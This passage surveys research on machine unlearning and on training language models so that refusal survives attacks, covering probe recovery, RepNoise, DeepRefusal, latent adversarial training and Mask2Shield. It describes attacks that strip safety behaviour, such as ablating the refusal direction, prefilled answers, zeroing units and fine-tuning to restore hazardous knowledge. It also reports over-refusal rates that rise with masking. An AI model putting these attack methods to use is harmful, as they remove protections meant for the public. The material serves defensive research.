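Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, use information theory to show how a model can keep a secret out of its output while its hidden states still hold it. They consider one step of text generation. The layers before the last step turn the context C into a final hidden vector R. The decoder then computes a score for every possible next token,

V = WR + b,

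and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, from which the model draws a token T. Let S be the sensitive content. For any direction v of length 1, they write

R = r₀ + (μ_S + ζ)v + ξ,

where r₀ is the average vector, μ_S is the average position along v for a given secret, ζ is the remaining variation along v, and ξ is everything perpendicular to v.

The decoder is ε-insensitive to v if moving R one unit along v changes every score by the same amount, to within ε. The definition allows a shared change because adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax output unchanged. In the earlier toy model, the scores for "refuse" and "answer" are the first two coordinates, so the decoder is insensitive to the third coordinate with ε = 0. The same is true of the diagonal direction (1, 1, 0), which raises both scores equally.

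If ζ is Gaussian with variance τ², and ζ and ξ are independent of the context and the secret, then in natural units

I(S;R) ≥ ½ ln(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²),

I(S;T|C) ≤ ε² Var(μ_S).

N is the entropy power, which for a Gaussian variable equals its variance.

The lower bound on the information in the hidden state uses only the position along v, which is a signal plus Gaussian noise, so the earlier calculation for noisy coordinates applies. The upper bound for the output comes from comparing two secrets s and s′. Apart from the shared change, each score differs between them by at most ε|μ_s − μ_s′|. The KL divergence between the two output distributions is at most half the square of this difference, and averaging that bound over pairs of secrets gives ε² Var(μ_S).

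Suppose that μ_S is Gaussian with variance 1 and that τ² and ε are both 0.01. The hidden vector then holds at least 3.33 bits about the secret, while the next token contains at most 0.00014 bits. The lower bound depends on the earlier layers and doesn't contain ε, so changing W alone could reduce the output's information about the secret to zero without changing the hidden vector.

The theorem's lower bound is uninformative for a yes-or-no secret, because a variable with finitely many values has zero entropy power, though the toy model shows that the conclusion still holds there. The output bound also holds the context fixed while the hidden-state bound doesn't, but this is harmless because the same proof works without fixing the context. Treating ζ as noise independent of the context is harder to justify, since the context completely determines the hidden vector in a real network. The theorem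 proves that a hidden state can hold more information than the output reveals, but it doesn't show that unlearning methods produce this gap.

### What generative probes recovered

To look for the gap in real models, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a new decoder on the hidden states of each layer. They used 80 percent of the questions and answers in the forget set for training, then had the decoder generate answers to the remaining questions, rather than pick from a few options as some probes do.

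The correct answer to one question was 2005, the year Paul O'Grady hosted a party for Elton John. After unlearning with NPO, the model produced 2004, but a decoder on its layer 28 produced 2005. Across the news articles in the MUSE benchmark, several unlearning methods almost eliminated word-for-word repetition from the output, but decoders on several layers still reproduced a significant amount of the text.

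RMU did better than NPO at suppressing correct answers to multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, with an accuracy of 31.2 percent compared with 42.5 percent. Earlier tests with linear probes had also found little of this information left in RMU's hidden states. However, the generative decoders recovered more from RMU than from NPO. A model can therefore fail to rank four options correctly and still hold enough information to write out the answer.

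These experiments don't directly test the mechanism in the theorem. A decoder on layer 28 can succeed where the model fails because later layers discard or reformat the information, even if the final matrix W is sensitive to every direction. The paper's results tables also include no model trained without the forget set, which would show how much a decoder can guess from the other questions.

Their remedy, PARS (probe-adversarial representation suppression), trains decoders on several layers while the model unlearns. The model minimizes

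forget loss + α × retain loss − β × average decoder loss,

so it is rewarded when even well-trained decoders fail. The table shows results on MUSE. SAM is a version of NPO designed to resist relearning, which here means 75 training steps on part of the forget set. All scores run from 0 to 100, and lower is better.

| Method | Text repeated | Facts recalled | Recalled within 64 samples | Text repeated after relearning | Facts recalled after relearning |
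|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 56.3 | 63.7 | 96.4 | – | – |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.3 | 90.9 | 41.5 | 50.1 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 42.3 | 83.3 | 41.3 | 50.1 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 40.1 | 80.6 | 26.8 | 45.3 |

PARS resists relearning best, but it is far from erasing the information completely. Compared with SAM, it lowers the two scores after relearning by 35 and 10 percent. The paper's text gives these reductions as 61 and 19 percent, which doesn't match its table. The text also calls forgetting on TOFU perfect, although the score fell only from 26.7 to 13.0. Recall of facts the model should still know was 41.7, about the same as for NPO and SAM but well below the original 55.2.

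The relearning test is better evidence for PARS than the failure of its decoders, because information can remain even when a probe fails to find it.

### Two audits

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, compare a model's hidden states before and after unlearning. They take the information that the original and unlearned models provide about whether a text belongs to the forget set, and decompose it into unique, redundant and synergistic parts. They call the information that both models provide residual knowledge, and the information that only the original provides unlearned knowledge.

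To estimate the residual, they train a linear probe on each model's final hidden layer and require the two probes to make the same predictions. Their estimate is the usual probe bound, computed with the average of the two probes' cross-entropies. The table gives the results in bits for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU. I added the last column.

| Method | Residual | Unlearned | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
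| Gradient ascent | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Gradient difference | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.08 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

A model retrained without the forget set had a residual of 0.002 bits, so the measure falls to almost zero when the information was never there. With a Gemma model, the unlearning method NPO scored better than RMU on a standard output test (0.73 against 0.56), but its residual was three times as large. Goel and colleagues also found that the residual correlated with the success of attacks that restore forgotten knowledge. These correlations, from 0.45 to 0.71, were higher than those for a common test of whether a model saw a text in training.

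The exact numbers are less reliable. By definition, the residual and unlearned parts add up to the information in the original model, so their sum should be the same for every method. The sums range from 0.63 to 0.89 bits, so at least one is off by 0.13 bits or more, which exceeds RMU's whole residual. The target is also narrow, since a hidden state could show that a question is about a forgotten author without holding any fact about that author's life.

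The other audit tests whether the original model can still use what the unlearned model computes. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, use the full model, which was trained on the forget set, a retain model trained without it, and the unlearned model. Activation patching copies hidden states from one model's run into another's. They replace the full model's hidden states one layer at a time, at the positions where it predicts the forgotten answer.

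They first copy from the retain model and measure how far the log-probability of the answer falls. This shows how much the full model depends on forgotten knowledge at that layer, and they drop any layer where the fall is 0.05 or less. They then copy from the unlearned model. A layer's erasure ratio is

fall with the unlearned model's states / fall with the retain model's states,

limited to between 0 and 1. The Unlearning Depth Score averages these ratios, giving more weight to layers with a larger fall in the first step. It is 0 if the knowledge is intact and 1 if the unlearned model's states are as unhelpful as the retain model's.

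In one example, a model had learned to reply "I don't know" instead of naming an author's genre, historical fiction. At layer 13, the log-probability fell by 1.299 with the retain model's states but by 0.299 with the unlearned model's, a ratio of 0.23. The score over all layers was 0.209, so most of the knowledge remained. Logit lens, which applies the model's final decoder to earlier layers, gave 0.801 on the same scale. The information had changed to a format that the full model's later layers could decode but the final decoder alone couldn't.

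Lee and colleagues tested the score on 60 models with one billion parameters, half of which had seen the forget set. In 97.1 percent of comparisons between the two groups, the score ranked the model that hadn't seen the set higher, the best result among 20 measures. A threshold of 0.77 best separated the groups. They also applied eight unlearning methods to produce 150 models. In each method's best configuration, chosen without using the score, only two of the eight methods exceeded 0.77. RMU and NPO fell below it, at 0.667 and 0.619.

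A low score is strong evidence that knowledge survives, because another model has used it. A high score is weaker evidence of erasure, because the copied states might hold the fact in a format that the full model can't use, or might give its later layers misleading input, as the spoofing effect does in ablation. Both audits also used facts that models had learned by fine-tuning, a kind that Deeb and Roger found easier to remove.

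Results for RMU depend heavily on the method used to recover the information. Goel and colleagues' linear probes recovered almost nothing after RMU, but Lee and colleagues' score groups it with the models that still hold the knowledge, and the generative decoders recovered a good deal from it. The experiments used different models and targets, so they don't strictly contradict each other. The simplest explanation is that RMU mainly makes the information harder to recover.

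### Representation Noising

Anyone who downloads a model can fine-tune it on harmful examples to undo its safety training. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, try to prevent this by removing the information that fine-tuning would build on. Their stated aim is to reduce I(Z;Y), where Z is the representation of a harmful text and Y the harmful output. Their method, RepNoise, minimizes

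stability loss + α × noise loss − β × harmful-text loss.

The stability loss is the ordinary prediction loss on harmless text, and keeping it low preserves the model's abilities. Subtracting the harmful-text loss makes the model worse at predicting harmful text. The noise loss measures how far the representations of harmful text are from standard Gaussian noise, and the method applies it layer by layer.

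RepNoise changes the model's weights so that a harmful text produces a vector that looks like a random draw, rather than adding noise when the model runs. This is a much larger change than a small perturbation. Take a representation with 4,096 coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Adding noise of standard deviation 0.1 moves it by a mean squared distance of about 41. Replacing it with an independent Gaussian draw moves it by 8,192, twice its mean squared length. If training fully succeeded and the vector no longer depended on the text, RepNoise would amount to masking the whole representation, and no information about the text would remain in it.

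The noise loss can't guarantee that, because it compares the distribution of vectors across many harmful texts with Gaussian noise, and the distribution can match perfectly while each vector still reveals its text. Suppose a coordinate follows a standard Gaussian distribution across harmful requests, but is always positive for requests about weapons and negative for an equal number about fraud. The noise loss for that coordinate is zero, but the coordinate still carries one full bit about the topic. The difference between noisy and normal vectors can also reveal that a request is harmful, just as the position of a mask can.

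RepNoise still did well in its original tests. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful questions with answers, at three learning rates, and scored the harmfulness of its replies from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning raised the undefended model's score from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74. With RepNoise, the score stayed between 0.08 and 0.13. When they removed the noise loss from the defence, the score reached 0.77 under the strongest attacks, so that term provided most of the protection. RepNoise lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, only from 46 to 45 percent, and the model could still learn harmless tasks.

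RepNoise also had to change the early layers to work. When Rosati and colleagues kept roughly the first ten layers fixed while applying it, the attacked model scored 0.73, as if it had no defence. After RepNoise, a linear probe was worse at telling harmful inputs from harmless ones. They take this as evidence that the information was removed, but a linear probe can't establish that. They acknowledge that higher learning rates, more data or harmful questions from a different dataset can defeat RepNoise.

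### How RepNoise did in later tests

Deeb and Roger applied their retraining test to a model that the RepNoise team supplied. After searching over many learning rates and training lengths, they recovered accuracy as high as they got by fine-tuning the original model. The weights therefore still contained at least enough of the information to answer the test questions.

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used RepNoise and seven other methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn hazardous biology. They then attacked the resulting models with prompts and by tampering (changing the activations or weights). The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives about 0.25.

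| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

RepNoise resisted prompts almost perfectly but failed against tampering. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. TAR resisted these attacks, but the model trained with it could barely write fluent text.

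An attacker can also use reinforcement learning, which relies on a second model to grade the replies and needs no harmful answers as training data. Feng, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *TokenBuncher*, found that RepNoise reduced harmfulness by only 2.7 percent under this attack, compared with 52.4 percent for a defence they designed against it. More broadly, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, found that defences from one stage of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from other stages.

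### When hiding the information is enough

When a company keeps its model on its own servers, information in the hidden states does no harm in principle if it never reaches users. Users who see only the replies can't learn more from the model than the replies contain. Deeb and Roger accept that removing the information is a stronger condition than safety strictly requires. RepNoise's score rose only from 0.29 to 0.30 under the best prompt attack, which shows that suppression can work well against users who can only send prompts.

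But the replies have to stay uninformative for every prompt and over many attempts. Under the assumptions of Reisizadeh and colleagues' theorem, the limit on what leaks grows in proportion to the number of samples. In their experiments, SAM never repeated the news articles in the standard test, but its recall score for facts rose from 42.3 to 83.3 when they drew 64 replies to each question. On TOFU, the 64-sample score was 96.7 for RMU, higher than the 84.3 for the model before unlearning.

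Prompt attacks are also hard to rule out because nobody can try them all, so tampering is a more cautious test even for a model that users can't modify. Che and colleagues found that the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of five prompt attacks on 64 of 65 unlearned models. It did at least as well as private attacks from the UK AI Security Institute on 60 of the 65.

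Suppressing an answer isn't enough if another party can see the hidden states, as when a phone sends activations to someone else's server, or if customers can fine-tune the model through the company's own service. Goel and colleagues argue that suppression also falls short of privacy laws that give people a right to have their data erased, because those laws concern what the model retains as well as what it reveals.

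The reply fails most clearly when the weights are public or stolen, because an attacker can then retrain every layer. In Che and colleagues' tests, a single training step raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight unlearning methods. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on 21 open-weight models, five of which had added defences, though not RepNoise. For every model, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 while lowering the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth.

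Leaving the knowledge out of the original training works better than unlearning it afterward. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained on data filtered to exclude dangerous biology resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text. An attacker has to teach these models the missing facts, whereas 16 steps were enough to bring back facts that unlearning had only hidden.

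## What does masking do when it is part of training?

Researchers can also mask part of a representation while training a model and remove the mask before using the model. The mask then affects the model's outputs only through how it changed the weights during training.

Masking during training serves two opposite purposes. Some researchers mask a concept so that the model learns a task without relying on that concept. Others mask the part of a model that produces a behaviour they want to keep, such as refusing harmful requests, so that the model learns additional ways to produce it.

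### Why a masked feature changes what the model learns

Suppose a model has two features, x₁ and x₂, which are both 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. It computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and refuses if the score is above 0.5. At first w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, so the model uses only x₁, and an attacker who deletes x₁ gets an answer to every harmful request.

Now train the model on harmful requests with the loss (1 − score)². Gradient descent changes each weight wᵢ by a small multiple of

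(1 − score) × xᵢ.

If the input isn't altered, the score is already 1, so neither weight changes. If the researcher masks x₁, the score falls to 0. Because x₁ is 0, w₁ can't change, so w₂ has to grow until it produces the right score alone. The table compares this with training in which an adversary lowers x₁ by a limited amount.

| Value of x₁ for harmful requests in training | Weights after training | Score if an attacker later deletes x₁ |
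|---|---|---|
| 1 (unaltered) | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.05, 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 1.2, 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0 (masked) | 1, 1 | 1 |

Lowering x₁ to 0.9 removes none of its information about harmfulness. The model can compensate by increasing both weights slightly, and it still depends almost entirely on x₁. Only the model trained with masking refuses after the attacker deletes x₁.

Random noise of standard deviation 0.1 in x₁ adds 0.01w₁² to the average loss, so a long training run would gradually shift the weight to x₂ if x₂ is noise-free. But the initial gradient is only 0.02, a hundredth of the gradient from masking. If x₂ instead has noise of standard deviation 1, the best solution gives x₁ a hundred times the weight of x₂.

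Masking during training doesn't always create redundancy. If the researcher masks only x₁, in half of the training passes, the loss reaches zero only at w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1. The single point of failure is now x₂ instead of x₁, and an attacker who searches again will delete x₂. If the researcher instead masks each feature independently half of the time, the best weights are 2/3 each, and the model still refuses when either feature is missing.

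That last scheme is dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen units to zero. Information dropout, a later variant, multiplies activations by random noise, and the network learns how much noise to apply to each one.

A masked autoencoder learns to predict the pixels in hidden patches of an image from the visible patches, so its training depends on redundancy between patches. *Learning Mask Invariant Mutual Information for Masked Image Modeling* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) adds two terms to the usual prediction loss. One rewards mutual information between the representations of differently masked copies of an image, and the other penalizes information about the input. After 400 passes through the data, the resulting network classified 83.9 percent of ImageNet images correctly, 0.5 percentage points more than an ordinary masked autoencoder after 1,600 passes.

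### Learning a task without an unwanted concept

Suppose x₁ is now a concept the model shouldn't use, and both weights start at zero. If the two features always agree in the training data, ordinary training gives each a weight of 0.5. If the researcher masks x₁ throughout training, w₁ stays at 0 and w₂ grows to 1. Both models give the same scores on the training data, but on a new input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the model trained without masking gives a score of 0.5 and the model trained with masking gives 0.

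Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning, or CAFT, applies this to language models. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, first use interpretability tools to find directions that represent unwanted concepts. During fine-tuning, they remove those directions with a linear projection. If the columns of a matrix V are perpendicular directions of length 1, the projection that removes them is

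h′ = h − VVᵀh,

where h is the original activation vector. With a single direction, this is the operation that turned (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) into (1.5, −1.5, 0.5) in the first section's table.

Casademunt and colleagues tested CAFT on three fine-tuning tasks. One involved emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task starts giving badly misaligned answers to general questions. CAFT reduced the number of misaligned answers by a factor of 10 without changing the training data or worsening performance on it.

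In the two-feature model, masking x₁ stops w₁ from changing. This suggests that masking during training prevents new reliance on the concept but doesn't undo reliance that the model already has. The projection also leaves any information about the concept that lies along other directions.

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) compares masking with noise directly. It uses demonstrations and instructions such as "Stay away from the laptop" to teach a robot arm how a person wants it to carry a mug. The robot's state is a list of 19 numbers that give the position and orientation of its hand and the positions of nearby objects. With few demonstrations, the learned reward function, which gives each state a score, can depend on irrelevant numbers. A language model therefore marks which numbers matter for each instruction.

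One version, explicit masking, sets the irrelevant numbers to zero before they reach the reward function. The other, Masked IRL, keeps all the numbers but adds noise to each irrelevant one in turn and penalizes any change in the reward. For a state s, the penalty is

Σ (1 − mⱼ) × |r(s⁽ʲ⁾) − r(s)|,

where r is the reward given the instruction, mⱼ is 1 if number j is relevant and 0 otherwise, and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state with noise added to number j.

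Explicit masking and Masked IRL both beat a model without masks when the masks were correct. With masks from the language model, Masked IRL still did well, but explicit masking did poorly, especially as the number of demonstrations grew. Hwang and colleagues explain that a wrong explicit mask deletes numbers that the reward function needs, and more demonstrations can't restore them. Masked IRL only discourages the reward function from using those numbers, so strong evidence in the demonstrations can outweigh a mistaken mask. On a real robot, with masks from the language model, Masked IRL's trajectories fell short of the best available ones by 45 percent less than those of the model without masks.

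This result doesn't contradict the two-feature example, in which the model only had to get the right answer despite the perturbation. Masked IRL penalizes the model's response to the noise itself. In a linear model, this penalty is proportional to |w₁|, so it can push w₁ to zero even if the noise is small, while the information about the irrelevant number stays in the state.

### Training a model to refuse without its refusal direction

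In many chat models, one direction in the representation strongly influences whether the model refuses. Adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model comply with harmful ones. An attacker who has the weights can therefore disable refusal without retraining.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, designed a method called DeepRefusal to prevent this. They subtract the average activation vector for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, at many layers and token positions, and keep the direction r̂ that controls refusal best. Then they fine-tune the model while randomly removing that direction:

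h′ = h − Q × M × r̂r̂ᵀh.

Q is drawn once for each layer and M once for each token position in that layer. Each is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the masking removes the direction from a given position with probability p², or a quarter of the time at the recommended p = 0.5. It applies to the outputs of attention and MLP blocks as well as to the running vector.

The training also covers prefilled answers, an attack in which someone writes the beginning of a harmful answer and has the model continue it. In some examples, the first 20 to 25 tokens of the answer are harmful, and the model has to refuse from there. The full loss is

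0.2 × loss on refusals after a harmful opening + 0.8 × loss on ordinary examples,

where each term is the negative log-probability of the desired reply, computed with the masked activations. The ordinary examples include helpful answers to harmless requests and refusals of harmful ones.

The next table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against Llama-3-8B-Instruct. "Optimized prompt" means that an algorithm searched for text to add to the request. The last row is for latent adversarial training, which perturbs activations instead of masking them.

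| Additional training | Refusal direction removed | Prefilled answer | Optimized prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 86.8% | 24.0% |
| Refusals | 83.5% | 82.7% | 62.0% |
| Refusals and harmful openings | 77.7% | 3.0% | 50.0% |
| Refusals and masking | 0.0% | 83.7% | 50.0% |
| All three (DeepRefusal) | 0.2% | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| Latent adversarial training | 91.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% |

The two main parts of DeepRefusal protect against different attacks, in each case the kind the model was trained on. Masking helps the model keep refusing when the refusal direction is removed, but doesn't protect against prefilled answers. Training on harmful openings does the reverse. Only the combination stopped optimized prompts, which neither part included.

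Masking did help against one other unfamiliar attack, requests disguised as computer code. When the training included no harmful openings, masking reduced the attack's success rate from 58.8 to 5.2 percent. But this benefit doesn't hold for every model, since the same attack still succeeded against Mistral-7B 73.5 percent of the time after the full DeepRefusal training. Removing the refusal direction from Llama-2-7B still worked 36.9 percent of the time, down from 90.4 percent.

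DeepRefusal had little effect on the general abilities of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 75.4 to 72.4 percent, compared with 72.1 percent after training on refusals and harmful openings without masking. A conversation quality score fell more, from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10.

### Varying the amount of masking

Xie and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with different values of p and kept the rest of the training the same, which isolates the effect of the mask. In the table, an attacker removes either the original model's refusal direction or a new one computed from the trained model. Over-refusal is the share of 200 harmless but risky-sounding requests that the model refused.

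| p | Share of positions masked | Success, original direction | Success, new direction | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 76.6% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 56.6% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 11.1% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.4% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

(The paper's main results give 0.2 percent instead of 3.3 for the new direction at p = 0.5, without explaining the difference.)

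At p = 0.3, the model still mostly refuses when its old direction is removed, but removing the new one disables refusal about as often as removal did when training used no masking. As in the two-feature example, the model seems to have replaced one point of failure with another. A defence tested only against the original direction could therefore look much stronger than it is. At p = 0.5, removing either direction fails to disable refusal.

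Xie and colleagues also attacked the finished model with directions found in other ways. An attack using a direction perpendicular to the usual refusal direction succeeded 90.6 percent of the time against the original model and never against DeepRefusal. The best of the other new attacks succeeded 1.3 percent of the time against DeepRefusal. These results are better evidence that refusal no longer depends on any single direction, though attackers could also remove several at once.

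Over-refusal also rises with p, reaching almost half of the test requests at p = 1. One likely reason is that the masking also applies to harmless training examples, which leaves the model with less information to tell harmless requests from harmful ones. Refusing in doubtful cases then keeps the loss on harmful requests low. Xie and colleagues don't test this explanation. They recommend p = 0.5 as the best compromise between protection and over-refusal.

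### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training looks for the perturbation that does the most damage within a size limit. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, use a targeted form of it. For each harmful request, an adversary finds

δ* = argmin L(z + δ, harmful answer), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where L is the model's loss on a given answer and z is its representation of the request. The model then trains to refuse with the representation z + δ*. The adversary changes the vectors at four layers, each with its own limit ε, and only at the positions of the request.

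In experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues, the method improved resistance to several prompt attacks. Prefilled answers succeeded against Llama-3-8B-Instruct 48.8 percent of the time before any additional training and 13.5 percent after refusal training, which here also lowered the probability of harmful answers. Adding perturbations to the training reduced this to 6.8 percent. The perturbations also made unlearning more durable. Relearning restored an average of 60 percent of the lost accuracy in models unlearned with perturbations, compared with 75 percent in models unlearned without them.

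The comparison with DeepRefusal fits the two-feature example. Training with bounded perturbations gave almost no protection against removing the refusal direction, an attack that succeeded 91.0 percent of the time, against 92.5 percent on the original model. It worked as well as DeepRefusal on prefilled answers. But the two methods used different training data and losses, and latent adversarial training left the answer's own positions unperturbed, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the size of the change. With a large enough ε, the adversary could also remove the refusal direction entirely. The experiment that varied p is better evidence for the effect of masking.

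In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) studied how training with bounded perturbations affects the refusal direction. They compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat: the original, one trained with perturbations at the fourth layer, and one trained with perturbations to the input word vectors. For each version, they computed the differences between its activations for harmful and harmless instructions and measured how much of the variation in those differences lay along a few directions.

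| Version | Variation along the first two directions | Refusals after removing its own refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 54% | 20.4% |
| Perturbed word vectors | 49% | 38.1% |
| Perturbed fourth layer | 74% | 16.9% |

Training with latent perturbations made refusal more concentrated, although Abbas and colleagues had expected it to spread over more directions. The refusal direction from the model trained this way was also the most effective for disabling refusal in all three versions. A model can evidently become more robust to bounded changes by making one signal stronger and cleaner, as happened when the first weight in the example grew from 1 to 1.05.

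Abbas and colleagues conclude that latent adversarial training made the model more vulnerable than the original to the removal of its own direction. The data don't clearly support this, since the 95 percent confidence intervals for 16.9 and 20.4 percent overlap, but they do indicate that the training gave no detectable protection. The result for perturbed word vectors is harder to fit into this account, because those perturbations were also bounded but nearly doubled the refusal rate.

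### Refusal feature adversarial training

*Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Do and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method that also masks the refusal direction during training. It is based on the finding that when a disguised request gets a harmful answer, it has typically moved the representation along the refusal direction, toward those of harmless requests. When Yu and colleagues reset the position along that direction to its usual value for harmful requests, the attacks became far less successful. Masking the direction in training therefore imitates an effect that many different attack prompts share.

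Their loss is

p × refusal loss with the direction removed + (1 − p) × refusal loss with it intact + loss on harmless requests,

with p = 0.5. They recompute the direction every four training steps, because it changes as the weights do. This is much cheaper than searching for a perturbation for every example. Each training step needs one and a half forward passes through the model and one backward pass, compared with eleven of each for latent adversarial training.

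Yu and colleagues also argue that removing the refusal direction approximates the worst possible perturbation. To test this, they added the refusal direction and 99 random vectors of the same length to the model's activations and ranked them by damage. The refusal directions from the last few layers ranked near the top. This is weak evidence, because almost every random vector in a space with thousands of dimensions is far from the worst case.

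Yu and colleagues test their models with an attack that sets the activations' position along the direction to its average for harmless requests instead of zero. In Llama 3, harmless requests aren't centred near zero along this direction, and zeroing it degraded the model's performance. They suggest that zeroing may push the activations outside their normal range. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

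| Model | Original | Refusal training | Latent adversarial training | Refusal feature adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 45.0% | 10.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | – | 21.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | – | 18.8% |

Masking again did much better than bounded perturbations. But the success rates aren't comparable with those of Xie and colleagues, who measured 92.5 percent for the original Llama model, because the two papers removed the direction differently and used different requests and judges.

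The papers disagree about whether to recompute the direction during training. When Xie and colleagues recomputed it in DeepRefusal, the recomputed directions were unstable, and removing the direction after training succeeded 75.8 percent of the time. Yu and colleagues got good results with recomputed directions, but their training differed in other ways. For example, they masked only harmful requests and left the first quarter of the layers alone. Neither paper identifies which difference matters.

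Some attack prompts still worked after Yu and colleagues' training. These prompts often made the model switch to another language or an informal dialect. Yu and colleagues had used harmless examples in standard English to compute the direction, so they suggest using more varied ones.

### Masking individual units

An attacker can also disable refusal by setting a small number of MLP units to zero. Ying, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mask2Shield*, train models to withstand this. They first fit linear probes that distinguish harmful from harmless requests by the units' activations, and select the units with unusually large positive coefficients. They set these units to zero whenever the model trains on a harmful request. The loss is

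5 × refusal loss with the units masked + 0.5 × KL divergence from the original model on harmless requests.

The KL term, which is computed without masking, keeps the model's answers to harmless requests close to those of the original model. Training uses only 600 pairs of harmful and harmless requests and usually takes less than an hour.

Ying and colleagues test the defence by using a different rule to select new units in the trained model and setting those units to zero. Across ten model configurations, the number of successful attacks out of 313 harmful requests fell from 80–279 to 1–44. The table gives four examples. The results for SafeNeuron, an earlier defence, come from its own paper.

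| Model | Original | SafeNeuron | Mask2Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 253 | 137 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 270 | 56 | 44 |
| Llama-3-8B | 261 | 54 | 1 |
| Gemma-7B | 210 | 23 | 30 |

SafeNeuron freezes the weights of the units linked to refusal and trains the rest of the model. In the two-feature example, freezing is weaker than masking because freezing w₁ at 1 leaves the score at 1 and the loss at zero, so w₂ never grows. In a real model, the loss isn't exactly zero, which may be why SafeNeuron still helps.

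Choosing the right units to mask is essential. Ying and colleagues repeated the training both without a mask and with one covering the same number of randomly chosen units.

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 220 | 120 | 225 |
| Random units masked | 209 | 103 | 217 |
| Selected units masked | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Selected units masked, no KL term | 0 | 1 | 4 |

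Random masking barely helps, presumably because the model can still use most of the units that support refusal. Leaving out the KL term gives equally strong protection, but the models then used refusal phrases in 27 to 73 of 100 answers to school mathematics problems, compared with none under the full method.

In a further test on Llama-3.2-1B, Ying and colleagues removed increasing shares of the highest-ranked units from the defended model. With 2 percent of the units removed, 11 of 313 attacks succeeded. With 5 percent removed, 18 succeeded, but only 68 percent of the responses were still coherent. With 10 percent removed, no responses were coherent, but the classifier still counted 16 as harmful, so some of the successes at 5 percent may also be misjudgments.

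The defence also worked against a second attack, TwinBreak, which removes units in five rounds. On one set of harmful requests, TwinBreak succeeded about 96 percent of the time against the original models and at most 6 percent against four models with the defence. On another test, however, the defended Gemma-2-9B had a higher average harmfulness score than the original model even before any attack (0.26 compared with 0.006). This may be an error by the scoring model, because other judges rated almost none of the defended model's answers harmful.

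The effect on general abilities varied. Accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 73.6 to 79.4 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and fell from 33.2 to 26.5 percent for Gemma-7B.

### Is the information still there after the mask?

Xie et al. and Ying et al. show that the trained models refuse harmful requests after losing a direction or a set of units, but neither paper measures mutual information. The refusals could have at least three explanations. Training may have copied the information about harmfulness into other parts of the representation. The representation may already have contained redundant copies, which later layers learned to read. Or the model may have learned to refuse whenever its activations look damaged, without using any information about the request.

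The third possibility is a particular concern for Mask2Shield and refusal feature adversarial training, which mask only harmful requests. As with the input-dependent masks described earlier, the mask then carries information about the answer. A model could do well in training by refusing whenever the masked part is missing. It would pass every test that used only harmful requests, but under attack it would also refuse harmless ones. DeepRefusal masks harmless requests too, so this shortcut would increase its training loss.

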